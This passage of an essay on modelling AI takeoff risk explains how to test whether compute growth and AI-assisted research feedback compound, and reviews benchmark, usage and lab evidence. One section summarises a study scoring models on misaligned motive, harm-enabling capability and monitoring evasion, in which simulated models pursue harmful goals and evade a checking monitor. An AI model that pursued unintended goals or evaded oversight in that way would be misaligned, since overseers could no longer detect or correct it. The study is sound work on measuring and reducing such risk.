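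| Links switched on | Risk by month 18, shortcut | Risk by month 18, full equation | Risk by the endpoint, full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| Compute growth only | 21% | 22% | 75% |
| Feedback only | 16% | 16% | 63% |
| Both | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The shortcut works well at month 18, because the longer exposure and the extra safety knowledge nearly cancel out. It fails completely for the risk by the endpoint, where it would give 75% in every run.

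Under the full equation, compute growth alone leads to as much risk by the endpoint as both links together. Without feedback, the laboratory takes 30 months instead of 18 to reach the endpoint and spends much of the extra time with its most dangerous models, which cancels the benefit of the additional safety research. Compute growth alone adds 0.92 to cumulative hazard and feedback alone adds 0.52, but the two together add only 0.91, so the interaction is now negative.

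In Gan's model, compute growth and feedback therefore strongly compound each other's effect on the risk over the next 18 months, but not on the risk over the whole takeoff, so a claim that they compound is incomplete without the period it covers.

### Testing one link at a time

Running every combination of links takes a lot of computation, so modellers are often tempted to remove only one link at a time from the finished model. In the example, removing feedback delays the endpoint by 12 months and removing compute growth delays it by 14, so each link looks fairly minor. Adding either link alone to a model with neither appears to save about 50 months. Both descriptions are correct, but to see the interaction, the modeller also needs a fourth run, with neither link in the first case and both links in the second.

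Lunt and colleagues discuss the same problem for the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago. They ask how much of the warmth came from carbon dioxide and how much from smaller ice sheets. As in the section on misuse, the answer depends on the order in which the modeller changes the two.

Lunt and colleagues average each factor's effect over all possible orders of changing the factors, as Shapley values do. Compute growth then accounts for 32 of the 63 months saved, and feedback for 31. These averages are convenient for dividing up a total, but they hide the interaction by splitting it between the factors. Lunt and colleagues recommend keeping the interaction separate when it is of interest, as in a test for coupling.

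For two links, the average just described is also the "main effect" that statisticians who design experiments report for each factor. Stein and Alpert's "pure contribution" is the effect of adding one link to the model with neither. Compute growth has a main effect of 32 months and a pure contribution of 51 months. *Factor Effects in Numerical Simulations* points out that the two methods give different estimates, so anyone reporting either number should name the method.

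Three links require eight runs and have three pairwise interactions, plus one that appears only when all three are on. Ten links would require 1,024 runs. A practical compromise is to give related links a common switch, such as a single switch for all paths through revenue, and to separate them later if the group matters.

### Cutting a loop but keeping its first effect

Replacing 10^*F* with 1 removes both the speed-up that better AI gives to research and the further improvement in AI that comes from faster research. To separate these effects, a modeller can let AI's help with research grow along the path that capability would follow without feedback.

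For Gan's equation, this means taking the capability path from the run with compute growth only and using it in the factor 10^*F*. AI then helps with research, but the resulting improvements do not increase its help.

| Treatment of AI's help | Capability at month 18 | Months to the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No help beyond the initial level | 0.39 | 30 |
| Help follows the no-feedback path | 0.63 | 21 |
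| Full loop | 1.00 | 18 |

Feedback adds 0.61 to capability by month 18, about 40% of it from the first round and 60% from later rounds. But the first round accounts for nearly 9 of the 12 months by which feedback brings the endpoint forward. A modeller who takes a capability forecast from elsewhere and uses it to speed up research has built the model in the middle row, even if the documentation describes a feedback loop.

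In larger models, several loops can operate at once, and the most important one may change over time. Researchers in system dynamics, a field that builds simulations from stocks and feedback loops, call the search for that loop "loop-dominance analysis". A common method is to switch off a loop for a particular period and see whether the output changes from speeding up to slowing down, or the reverse.

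Gan's equation allows a more direct comparison, because the growth rate of its pace is the sum of two parts. Compute growth contributes a constant 5.8% a month. Feedback from AI's help contributes 2.8% a month at the start, overtakes compute growth as the main cause of acceleration in month 7, and reaches 80% a month at the end.

### Measuring loop strength with a 1% change

A modeller can measure a loop's total effect by switching it off, but needs the loop strength to tell whether the loop can sustain acceleration on its own.

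To measure a loop's strength, the modeller cuts the loop at one variable, feeds the rest of the model a value 1% higher than in the original run, and keeps all outside inputs unchanged. If the model settles at a calculated value for that variable 0.6% higher than in the original run, the loop strength is 0.6.

If the modeller forgets to cut the loop, a permanent 1% push will grow to 2.5% after all the rounds of feedback, by the multiplier formula from the section on feedback. The modeller might then mistake 2.5 for the loop strength and conclude that growth accelerates by itself.

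The result can also change during a run, so the modeller has to repeat the measurement at several dates. In METR's model of research automation, the loop strength is proportional to the share of tasks that AI can do. With mid-range parameters, it is about 0.04 when AI can do 40% of the tasks and approaches 0.1 as the share nears 100%. If the simulation includes random events, both runs should use the same random numbers, because chance differences between them may otherwise hide the effect of a 1% change.

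This procedure does not give a finite loop strength for Gan's equation, because the equation does not make ideas harder to find. A permanent 1% increase in AI's help therefore leads to a difference in capability that keeps growing. The immediate response is still informative. If research productivity, the factor 10^*F*, is 1% higher, its monthly gain is 2% higher. One percentage point comes from faster research and the other from the larger base to which the improvement applies.

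This total elasticity of 2 is well above the threshold of 1. With compute constant and no endpoint, research productivity would become infinite after 35 months. Gan's exponential function for AI's help therefore builds self-sustaining acceleration into the model, so the simulation can't be evidence that such acceleration will happen.

Percentage changes must also make sense for the variable. Gan's capability index starts at zero, so raising the index itself by 1% at the start would change nothing.

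### Delays and time steps

A loop with a long delay can be as strong as a fast one but have far less effect by a given date. Gan's companion paper makes this easy to test, because one of its rules allows only older AI models to help with research. A lag of six months postpones the endpoint from month 18 to about month 24 and reduces capability at month 18 from 1.00 to 0.47. Gan finds that a lag of 21 months delays milestones by at most 12 months.

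With constant compute, any fixed delay before new models help with research also prevents research productivity from becoming infinite at a particular date, although its growth still keeps speeding up. A forecast of a "singularity" within a few years may therefore depend on assuming that new models help immediately.

Time steps can have a similar effect by accident. A simple simulation calculates the pace at the start of each step and applies it until the next step begins. If the step is a month, AI's help stays at its old level for a month even though capability is rising. The next table shows the size of this effect for Gan's equation with both links on.

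| Time step | Capability at month 18 |
|---|---|
| Three months | 0.57 |
| One month | 0.76 |
| Exact solution | 1.00 |

The error from long time steps is much smaller without feedback. With compute growth only, a monthly step gives a capability of 0.38 at month 18 instead of 0.39. Long steps therefore make the feedback look weaker than it is, and a modeller could mistake numerical error for weak coupling.

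If the results change with the size of the step, the modeller can halve the step until they stop changing, or use a more accurate method of solving the equations. Large climate models have this problem too. *A New Experimental Strategy Identifies Sources of Undesirable Model Sensitivities*, from the US Department of Energy's climate-modelling project E3SM, traces such sensitivities to their sources.

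### Interactions between uncertain inputs

Links are either on or off in the runs above, but most inputs to a risk model are uncertain numbers. A simulation typically draws them at random from ranges and produces a spread of results. Sobol indices divide the variance of those results among the inputs and their interactions.

The method relies on a theorem about splitting a function into parts that depend on one input, on two inputs, and so on. Sobol' (1990) proved the theorem in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*. The standard reference, *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol', 2001), shows how to estimate the indices from random draws.

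An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that the input explains on its own. To find it, a modeller fixes the input at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many values. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the output's total variance. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input, so subtracting the first-order index from it gives the share due to those interactions, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains.

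Suppose an output *Y* is the product of two independent inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.

- The mean square of each input is its variance plus its squared mean, or 2. The mean square of *Y* is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, and its variance is 4 − 1 = 3.
- With *X*₁ fixed, the average of *Y* equals *X*₁, because *X*₂ averages 1. These averages have a variance of 1, so the first-order index of *X*₁ is one-third.
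- The first-order index of *X*₂ is also one-third, which leaves one-third for the interaction.

Each total index is two-thirds. The two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

If the inputs are always positive, taking the logarithm of *Y* removes the interaction, as in the first section. This case is simple to check, because in a purely additive model the first-order indices add up to 1, and so do the total indices (*The Uranie platform*, 2018).

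The share of the variance of *Y* that comes from interaction also depends on how uncertain the inputs are. If each input had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the share would be only 0.5%. With a variance of 4, it would be two-thirds. The formula is the same in all three cases, so a modeller can make an interaction look more important just by widening the input ranges.

For similar reasons, Sobol indices are not comparable with the results of factor separation. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of the two links in Gan's equation is on. Interaction then accounts for 18% of the variance in capability at month 18, although it makes up 67% of the joint gain.

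Sobol indices also can't distinguish multiplication from feedback. The product of *X*₁ and *X*₂ contains no loop, yet a third of its variance comes from interaction. To detect a loop, the modeller has to include the switch that turns it on or off as an input, or use the earlier steps of the test.

A model with *n* inputs has 2^*n* − 1 indices (*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, 2012), so METR's eight parameters give 255. Modellers therefore usually estimate only the first-order and total indices.

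METR's published sensitivity analysis plots the median date of 99% automation against one parameter at a time while drawing the others at random, so it shows the parameters' separate effects. But Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and rapidly diminishing returns, which is a claim about two parameters together. Total sensitivity indices would show how much of the uncertainty comes from combinations like this one.

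### Correlated inputs mistaken for causal links

Sobol's division of the variance works only for independent inputs. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) warns that the first-order indices can add up to more than the total variance when inputs are correlated.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the example above always have the same value. Anyone who knows one of them can then calculate *Y* exactly, so both first-order indices are 1 and their sum is 2. The average of *Y* also doubles, from 1 to 2. Neither input affects the other, but someone who saw only these results could easily believe that the inputs reinforce each other.

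In a model of AI development, compute and algorithmic efficiency might be correlated because investors' money pays for both chips and researchers. If that funding stopped, growth in both would slow. A ban on chip exports would reduce compute but not the number of researchers, so efficiency might keep growing at first. A modeller who had modelled the correlation as a causal link from compute to efficiency would predict an immediate slowdown in both.

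The on/off test can reveal this mistake. The modeller lowers compute by hand in every random draw, keeps the other drawn values fixed, and checks whether efficiency changes. If it does, the model contains a causal link, and the modeller needs evidence for that link beyond the correlation.

The way a modeller sets up the draws can also create correlations. METR's model has one exponent for labour and one for compute. Kwa draws their sum and labour's share of it, then calculates the exponents from these, so the two exponents are not independent. Sobol indices would be valid for the sum and the share, but not for the exponents.

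### Feedback added to a trend that already contains it

A modeller who takes a growth rate from recent data and then adds a feedback loop may forget that the loop was already operating when the data were collected, and so count its effect twice.

This could easily happen with METR's parameters. Efficiency grows 5-fold a year at the start of Kwa's simulation, and that rate already includes help from AI, which he puts at an uplift of 1.33 to 2. A modeller who treated 5-fold growth as the rate without AI and then doubled the pace of research would get 25-fold growth a year.

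The error is smaller if human labour has a small weight in research. With an exponent of 0.2 for labour, a 2-fold uplift raises research output by only 15%. Counting the uplift twice raises modelled growth from 5-fold to 6.4-fold a year, and after three years the modelled efficiency is still about twice what it should be.

Double counting would be more serious in Gan's model. His 18-month takeoff already includes AI's growing help with research. If a modeller treated this full-speed path as the trend without feedback and multiplied its pace by 10^*F* again, the endpoint would arrive after 13.7 months instead of 18.

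The modeller can avoid this problem by refitting the other parameters after adding a loop, so that the complete model still reproduces the same data. The starting growth rate then stays the same, and the loop affects the forecast only through further changes in how much AI helps.

Refitting also changes what a modeller measures by removing a link. Without refitting, Gan's equation takes 30 months to reach the endpoint when the feedback is off, which is an estimate of how long the takeoff would last if AI stopped getting better at helping. If a forecaster instead watched the first six months, ignored the feedback, and fitted a model with compute growth only, the fitted starting pace would be slightly higher. The forecast would then be about 28 months, roughly 10 months longer than the true answer of 18, because the model leaves out the feedback. Both comparisons are useful as long as the modeller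 says which one the numbers come from.

### Interaction coefficients with no source

The easiest way to put compounding into a model is to add a term for it. For example, a modeller might score compute and capability from 0 to 1 and write

hazard = initial hazard × (1 + 0.5 × compute + 0.5 × capability + *c* × compute × capability).

When both scores reach 1, the hazard doubles if *c* is 0, triples if *c* is 1, and rises sevenfold if *c* is 5. If *c* has no source, the conclusion that the two quantities compound has none either. The on/off test would still show a large interaction, because it measures only the model's behaviour.

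Such a coefficient can also be interpreted only in terms of the scales used. If the compute score ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, part of the interaction would become a separate effect of capability, although the predictions could stay the same. Experts would find such a number hard to estimate, and an estimate made for one model would not be useful in another.

It is better to derive the interaction from a mechanism with measurable parts. In Gan's equation, the interaction between compute and feedback follows from two assumptions, the exponent on research compute and the tenfold gain from AI's help, rather than from a separate coefficient. Laboratories could test the first assumption with the compute experiment suggested in the section on simulations, and the second by comparing research done with older and newer AI models.

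Until such evidence exists, the modeller can at least show how much the length of the takeoff depends on the guess. With the same starting pace, the takeoff lasts 23 months if AI's help reaches 3-fold, 18 months if it reaches 10-fold, and 12 months if it reaches 100-fold. The modeller should also include a version with no AI help, in which the takeoff lasts 30 months.

Labelling each parameter by its source also helps. Gan marks each one as a target from the AI Futures Project's scenario, an assumption, a value fitted to the targets, or something the model implies. A reader can then see that the interaction between compute growth and feedback rests on assumptions.

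## Do the data show that the links are compounding?

Modellers can test a link's effect by rerunning a simulation without it. Real AI progress has happened only once, with all the links active, so any change in its pace has several possible causes. To show that the links compound, researchers need to find a pattern that feedback would produce and the other possible causes would not.

### What each explanation predicts

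If there is feedback, growth should speed up as capability rises, even if nothing outside the loop changes. But laboratories have kept hiring people and buying chips, so a steeper capability curve might be due only to the added staff and chips, or to a new training method that people invented without AI's help.

| Explanation | Growth rate while compute and staff grow steadily | Growth rate once compute and staff stop growing |
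|---|---|---|
| More compute | Constant | Falls |
| A new training method | Rises once, then constant | Falls |
| Feedback below the threshold | Rises while feedback strengthens, then constant | Falls more gradually |
| Feedback above the threshold | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Data for the last column would settle the question, but no leading laboratory has stopped growing for long enough to provide them. The public record covers only the middle column, where a new method and either kind of feedback can look the same for a year or two. If compute growth itself speeds up, all four explanations can look the same for that long.

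A loop can also cross the threshold without a visible change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models a small extra gain past the threshold as growing at a yearly rate of at most ln *R* / τ, where *R* is the ratio of feedback to rising difficulty and τ is the delay before better AI speeds up research. If *R* is 1.1 and the delay is six months, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. Fast growth is also weak evidence of strong feedback, because a laboratory with enough chips and people can advance quickly without strong feedback.

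### Capability sped up in 2024 and has kept a steady pace since

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted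 nearly as well, so the method does not rule out a gradual acceleration.

A jump followed by a new straight line looks more like the arrival of a new method than like growing feedback. At about the same time, laboratories expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and gave models more compute for each answer. An influential study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that early-2025 AI slowed programmers down, so feedback from AI can hardly have caused an acceleration that began in 2024.

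The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

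The index has risen at a nearly constant rate since late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models without reasoning. In the scores behind this estimate, the record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

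In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead with a score of 166. The trend line had predicted 165.3 for the start of that month, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. For early December 2026, it predicts 168.8, with a range of 165 to 175, so a new model would have to score above 175 to clearly break from the trend.

These ranges are too wide to rule out a slow acceleration. If the pace had started at 14 points a year in September 2024 and risen by 10% a year, the index would now be only about 3 points above a straight line.

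A large change in feedback would be easier to detect. By the multiplier formula from the section on feedback, if loop strength rose from 0.4 to 0.6 and outside inputs kept growing at the same rate, growth would eventually be 1.5 times as fast. The index would then rise 21 points a year instead of 14, and the public scores have shown no speedup close to that size.

But outside inputs may not have grown at the same rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Slower chip growth could have reduced the index's pace while stronger feedback raised it, keeping the index on its line. The straight line therefore fits both accounts, as do the steady trends in the section on compute.

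### Time horizons ran into a ceiling

METR's time horizons show a larger acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they are growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Spending on a new kind of training can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the budget. This would explain the acceleration without any feedback from AI, and the predicted slowdown should have been easy to check.

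The best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely just when the slowdown was due. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last update logged in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026 was from May. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. An interval that wide is compatible with either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

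Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon for 50% success rose about 2.4-fold, but the horizon for 80% success rose only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes. Someone who plans to hand work to an AI system without checking it would have seen much less progress than the headline 50% figure suggests.

METR has since added longer tasks, but changing the set of tasks can itself change the measured trend. When METR added some tasks and removed flawed ones for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the growth rate rose considerably.

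*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately measures the length of tasks that a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Under an earlier forecast from the same project, based on data up to April 2026, models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, well ahead of that forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, and one model is not enough to show whether the trend has changed. The result also doesn't show how much AI contributed to Astra's development.

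### Use, output and research speed

Laboratories have published many figures on the link from capability to research, but most measure how much researchers use AI or how much work they produce. The feedback loop depends instead on how quickly the methods for building AI improve.

Use of AI agents at OpenAI has grown sharply. The company reports that before June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI services a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

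Willison (2026) notes that spending per researcher stayed at about $150 a day in early summer, then quadrupled by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, better AI leads to heavier use within weeks, much faster than it leads to more chips.

However, heavier use may add little to research, since an agent that runs all night and fails still counts as a full workday. Mathematics gives an idea of how large the gap between use and contribution could be. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

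Output measured in code has also risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But lines of code are an intermediate product. Studies of software development have found that coding activity rose far more than the number of finished releases, probably because people still have to decide what to build, review it and test it.

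A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast while everything else stays the same, the project takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or about 74%, of its original time. Research is then only 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast.

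Results from tests of research skill are mixed. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published with recent models, AI generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that such results are hard to put on a common scale, and that test questions differ from the problems that come up when training a real model.

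### Has research at Anthropic doubled in speed?

The most direct evidence on research speed comes from Anthropic, and it is mixed. The company reported no sustained twofold acceleration, while METR's assessment, mentioned in the first section, found a roughly twofold acceleration that compute growth did not explain. Both findings can be right if the faster pace is recent or does not last.

Anthropic's public scores on Epoch AI's index show how much such a comparison depends on the dates. The scores rose at 11 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and at 23 points a year, about twice as fast, from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the earlier rate is 14 points a year if the period begins with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the later rate is about 18 if the period ends with Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September 2026.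 With both changes, the later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one.

Even a lasting doubling would not prove that AI caused it. Ruling out compute removes one explanation from the table above, but Anthropic might have hired more researchers, bought better training data or found a better method. If AI did cause the doubling, the feedback could still be below the threshold.

Public scores may also lag behind the change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers from AI companies, government and universities. It finds that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Feedback could therefore strengthen inside a company for some time before it affects any public index.

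The workshop participants also disagreed about whether more data of this kind would help. People who expect AI research to hit bottlenecks can accept that AI does a growing share of the work and still predict that progress will level off, while people who expect an explosion see the same growth as its beginning. Toner and colleagues conclude that better indicators would be valuable but may not resolve the dispute, because each side interprets them using different assumptions about how AI research works.

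### Have events followed the *AI 2027* scenario?

The link from capability to scenario progress is the hardest to test, because the harms in the most serious scenarios have not happened. One approach is to compare real events with a dated scenario. The AI Futures Project did this for its own *AI 2027* and found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months.

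This result is little evidence for or against compounding. In *AI 2027*, AI has its largest effects on research after it takes over coding, which the model behind the scenario predicted for early 2027. A scenario without any feedback could have included much the same predictions for 2025.

A pace of 65% is also hard to extrapolate. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the model's date for a superhuman coder would become 32, moving the date from January 2027 to about the end of that year. The group's revised model gives a much later date, mostly because of new equations and parameters, so that date is not evidence about how strong the feedback is.

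The grading also cannot show whether the scenario's path leads to harm, because most of what the group could check in 2025 concerned AI development, and the dangerous steps come later. Accurate predictions about benchmarks or spending would not make those steps more likely.

### A loss-of-control score and simulated failures

Another approach is to measure the conditions for harm directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 AI models a score for three factors:

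- *misaligned motive*, the tendency to pursue goals that people did not intend;
- *harm-enabling capability*, such as the ability to act autonomously or carry out cyberattacks;
- *monitoring evasion*, the ability to keep going despite oversight.

Each factor combines the results of several tests, 29 in all. The overall score is the product of the three factors, so it is low if any one of them is low. Three factors of 0.5 would give a score of 0.125. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

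Huang and colleagues then placed the models in 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variants each. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a second AI system checking the record afterwards missed it. Across the 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

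The sample is only thirteen models, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because five of the models belong to the same family, Alibaba's Qwen.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often, mainly because it was more likely to try to evade monitoring. A risk model that derives scenario progress from capability alone would have missed this difference.

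Three of the Qwen models can run with or without extended reasoning, which also allows a cleaner comparison. Turning on reasoning raised their scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33% and generally raised their capability. The combined score multiplies these increases, as the misuse models do, without any feedback loop.

### Do the three factors really multiply?

A high correlation does not show that multiplying the factors is correct, since an average of the same three factors might rank the models in a similar order. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves open how the factors interact. Their experiments on reducing risk come closer to testing this, because they changed one factor at a time in the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, and then two together.

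| Change to the model or its monitoring | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Training against its most pronounced misaligned motives | 25% |
| A monitor told which evasion tactics to expect | 30% |
| Both | 22% |

These are the four runs that factor separation requires. With both changes, the failure rate should be 23% if the effects add and 23.4% if they multiply. The observed 22% is close to both, and with 400 cases per run, chance can move a result by 2 points. The experiment shows that lowering these factors reduces failures, but the changes were too small to show how the effects combine. Larger changes would separate the two predictions. If each change halved the failure rate on its own, adding the effects would predict no failures, while multiplying them would predict 8%.

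Failure rates in these simulations are also not estimates of real danger. Huang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour, and each one combines aspects of motive, capability and evasion that the score also measures. The AI system that checked the records was weaker than many of the models it judged, but a company might use a better one and add human reviewers. The study also covers only one set of models at one time, so researchers would have to repeat it on several generations of models from the same developers to learn whether scenario progress speeds up as capability grows.

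Data on actual harm are sparse. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, and detected no increase after the release of Claude Fable 5. This is some evidence against a sudden wave of common attacks. But a poll cannot detect a small rise in the chance of a rare catastrophe, and criminals may take longer than three months to adopt a new tool.

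### Randomised access to models and compute

Deliberately changing one link would give better evidence. Laboratories often introduce new models in stages, so they could randomly choose which research teams get a new model first. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial like this to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity.

The models should be several index points apart. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about a 15% gain in research productivity per point, and the rough estimate for recent years is 9%. With models one point apart, a trial would have to tell a 15% gain from a 9% gain. With models five points apart, roughly the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the gains would be 101% and 54%, which are much easier to tell apart.

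In a trial comparing teams that use an older model with teams that use a newer one, improvement in algorithmic efficiency would be a better outcome to measure than lines of code, which only measure activity. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries from one another during the trial. Otherwise, the teams with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the newer one, and the measured effect would be too small.

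Trials that vary compute and the number of researchers, as suggested in the section on simulations, would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Laboratories could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

But doubling may be too small a change for the survey to be useful. Under the formula for research effort in the section on simulations, doubling labour raises effort 1.33-fold if labour and compute are strong complements (σ = 0.5) and 1.46-fold if they are substitutes (σ = 2). Few managers could estimate the effect precisely enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the labour, the difference would be easier to see, at 1.8-fold versus 4.3-fold, but managers have less experience of such a large change.

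### Learning from pauses and shortages

The pauses of 2026 offer a rougher test. An analyst could compare the rate of efficiency gains at a paused laboratory before, during and after the pause with the rate at a laboratory that did not pause. If the paused laboratory halted training runs but its researchers kept their AI tools, the comparison would show how much progress depends on compute. It would instead show how much AI contributes to progress if the researchers lost access to the best models but continued experiments with older ones.

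Other things also change during a pause, because pauses usually follow an incident and the laboratory may move its best people to security at the same time. A two-week pause is much shorter than training runs that last months, so it would show immediate effects but miss most of the feedback through better models.

Compute shortages can last longer. Those caused by a late chip delivery or a delayed power connection are especially informative, because the cause is unrelated to how well research is going. If efficiency gains slow in proportion to experimental compute, the result supports the one-way models of Whitfill and colleagues. If they hardly slow while researchers use AI to design better experiments, AI labour is making up for some of the missing compute.

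### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories could fill some gaps in the data without new studies by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI models. Without these figures, it is hard to interpret the 100-fold rise that OpenAI reported in the share of research compute used for coding models.

In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, each input adds to the growth of research effort in proportion to its share of spending. If the share spent on running coding models rose 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10% of all research spending, this would add only about 10% to research effort. A 100-fold rise from 0.5% to 50% would add about 64%.

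Laboratories could also publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and measure efficiency gains at several scales, which would help distinguish progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a proposed classification of AI research tasks for tracking which ones are not yet automated. Repeated measurements with it could show whether the tasks still done by humans are starting to slow the rest of the research.

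At the time of the workshop report, outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Toner and colleagues note that early transparency laws for AI developers do not focus on research automation. A company that chooses its own measures may publish the ones that have grown most, which tend to be measures of use.

### Scoring forecasts with and without the coupling

Forecasters can test a link by publishing two versions of the same model, one with feedback and one without, both fitted to the same past data. After a year, they enter the actual growth in compute and staff into both versions and compare the predictions with what happened. Using the actual growth keeps wrong guesses about investment from affecting the comparison.

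It may take a long time to tell the two versions apart. Suppose the version without feedback predicts a steady gain of 14 index points a year, while in the version with feedback the pace rises evenly from 14 to 21 points a year over the first year and then stays there. The predictions differ by 3.5 points after one year, which is within the current margin of error, and by 10.5 points after two, which is well outside it.

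Forecasting individual links could provide an answer sooner. The two versions' forecasts might differ early on for how much compute a laboratory needs each month to repeat a standard training result, because feedback affects the speed of research before it affects the best public model. To test these forecasts, a laboratory would have to make the same measurement every month and publish the results even when they show no acceleration.
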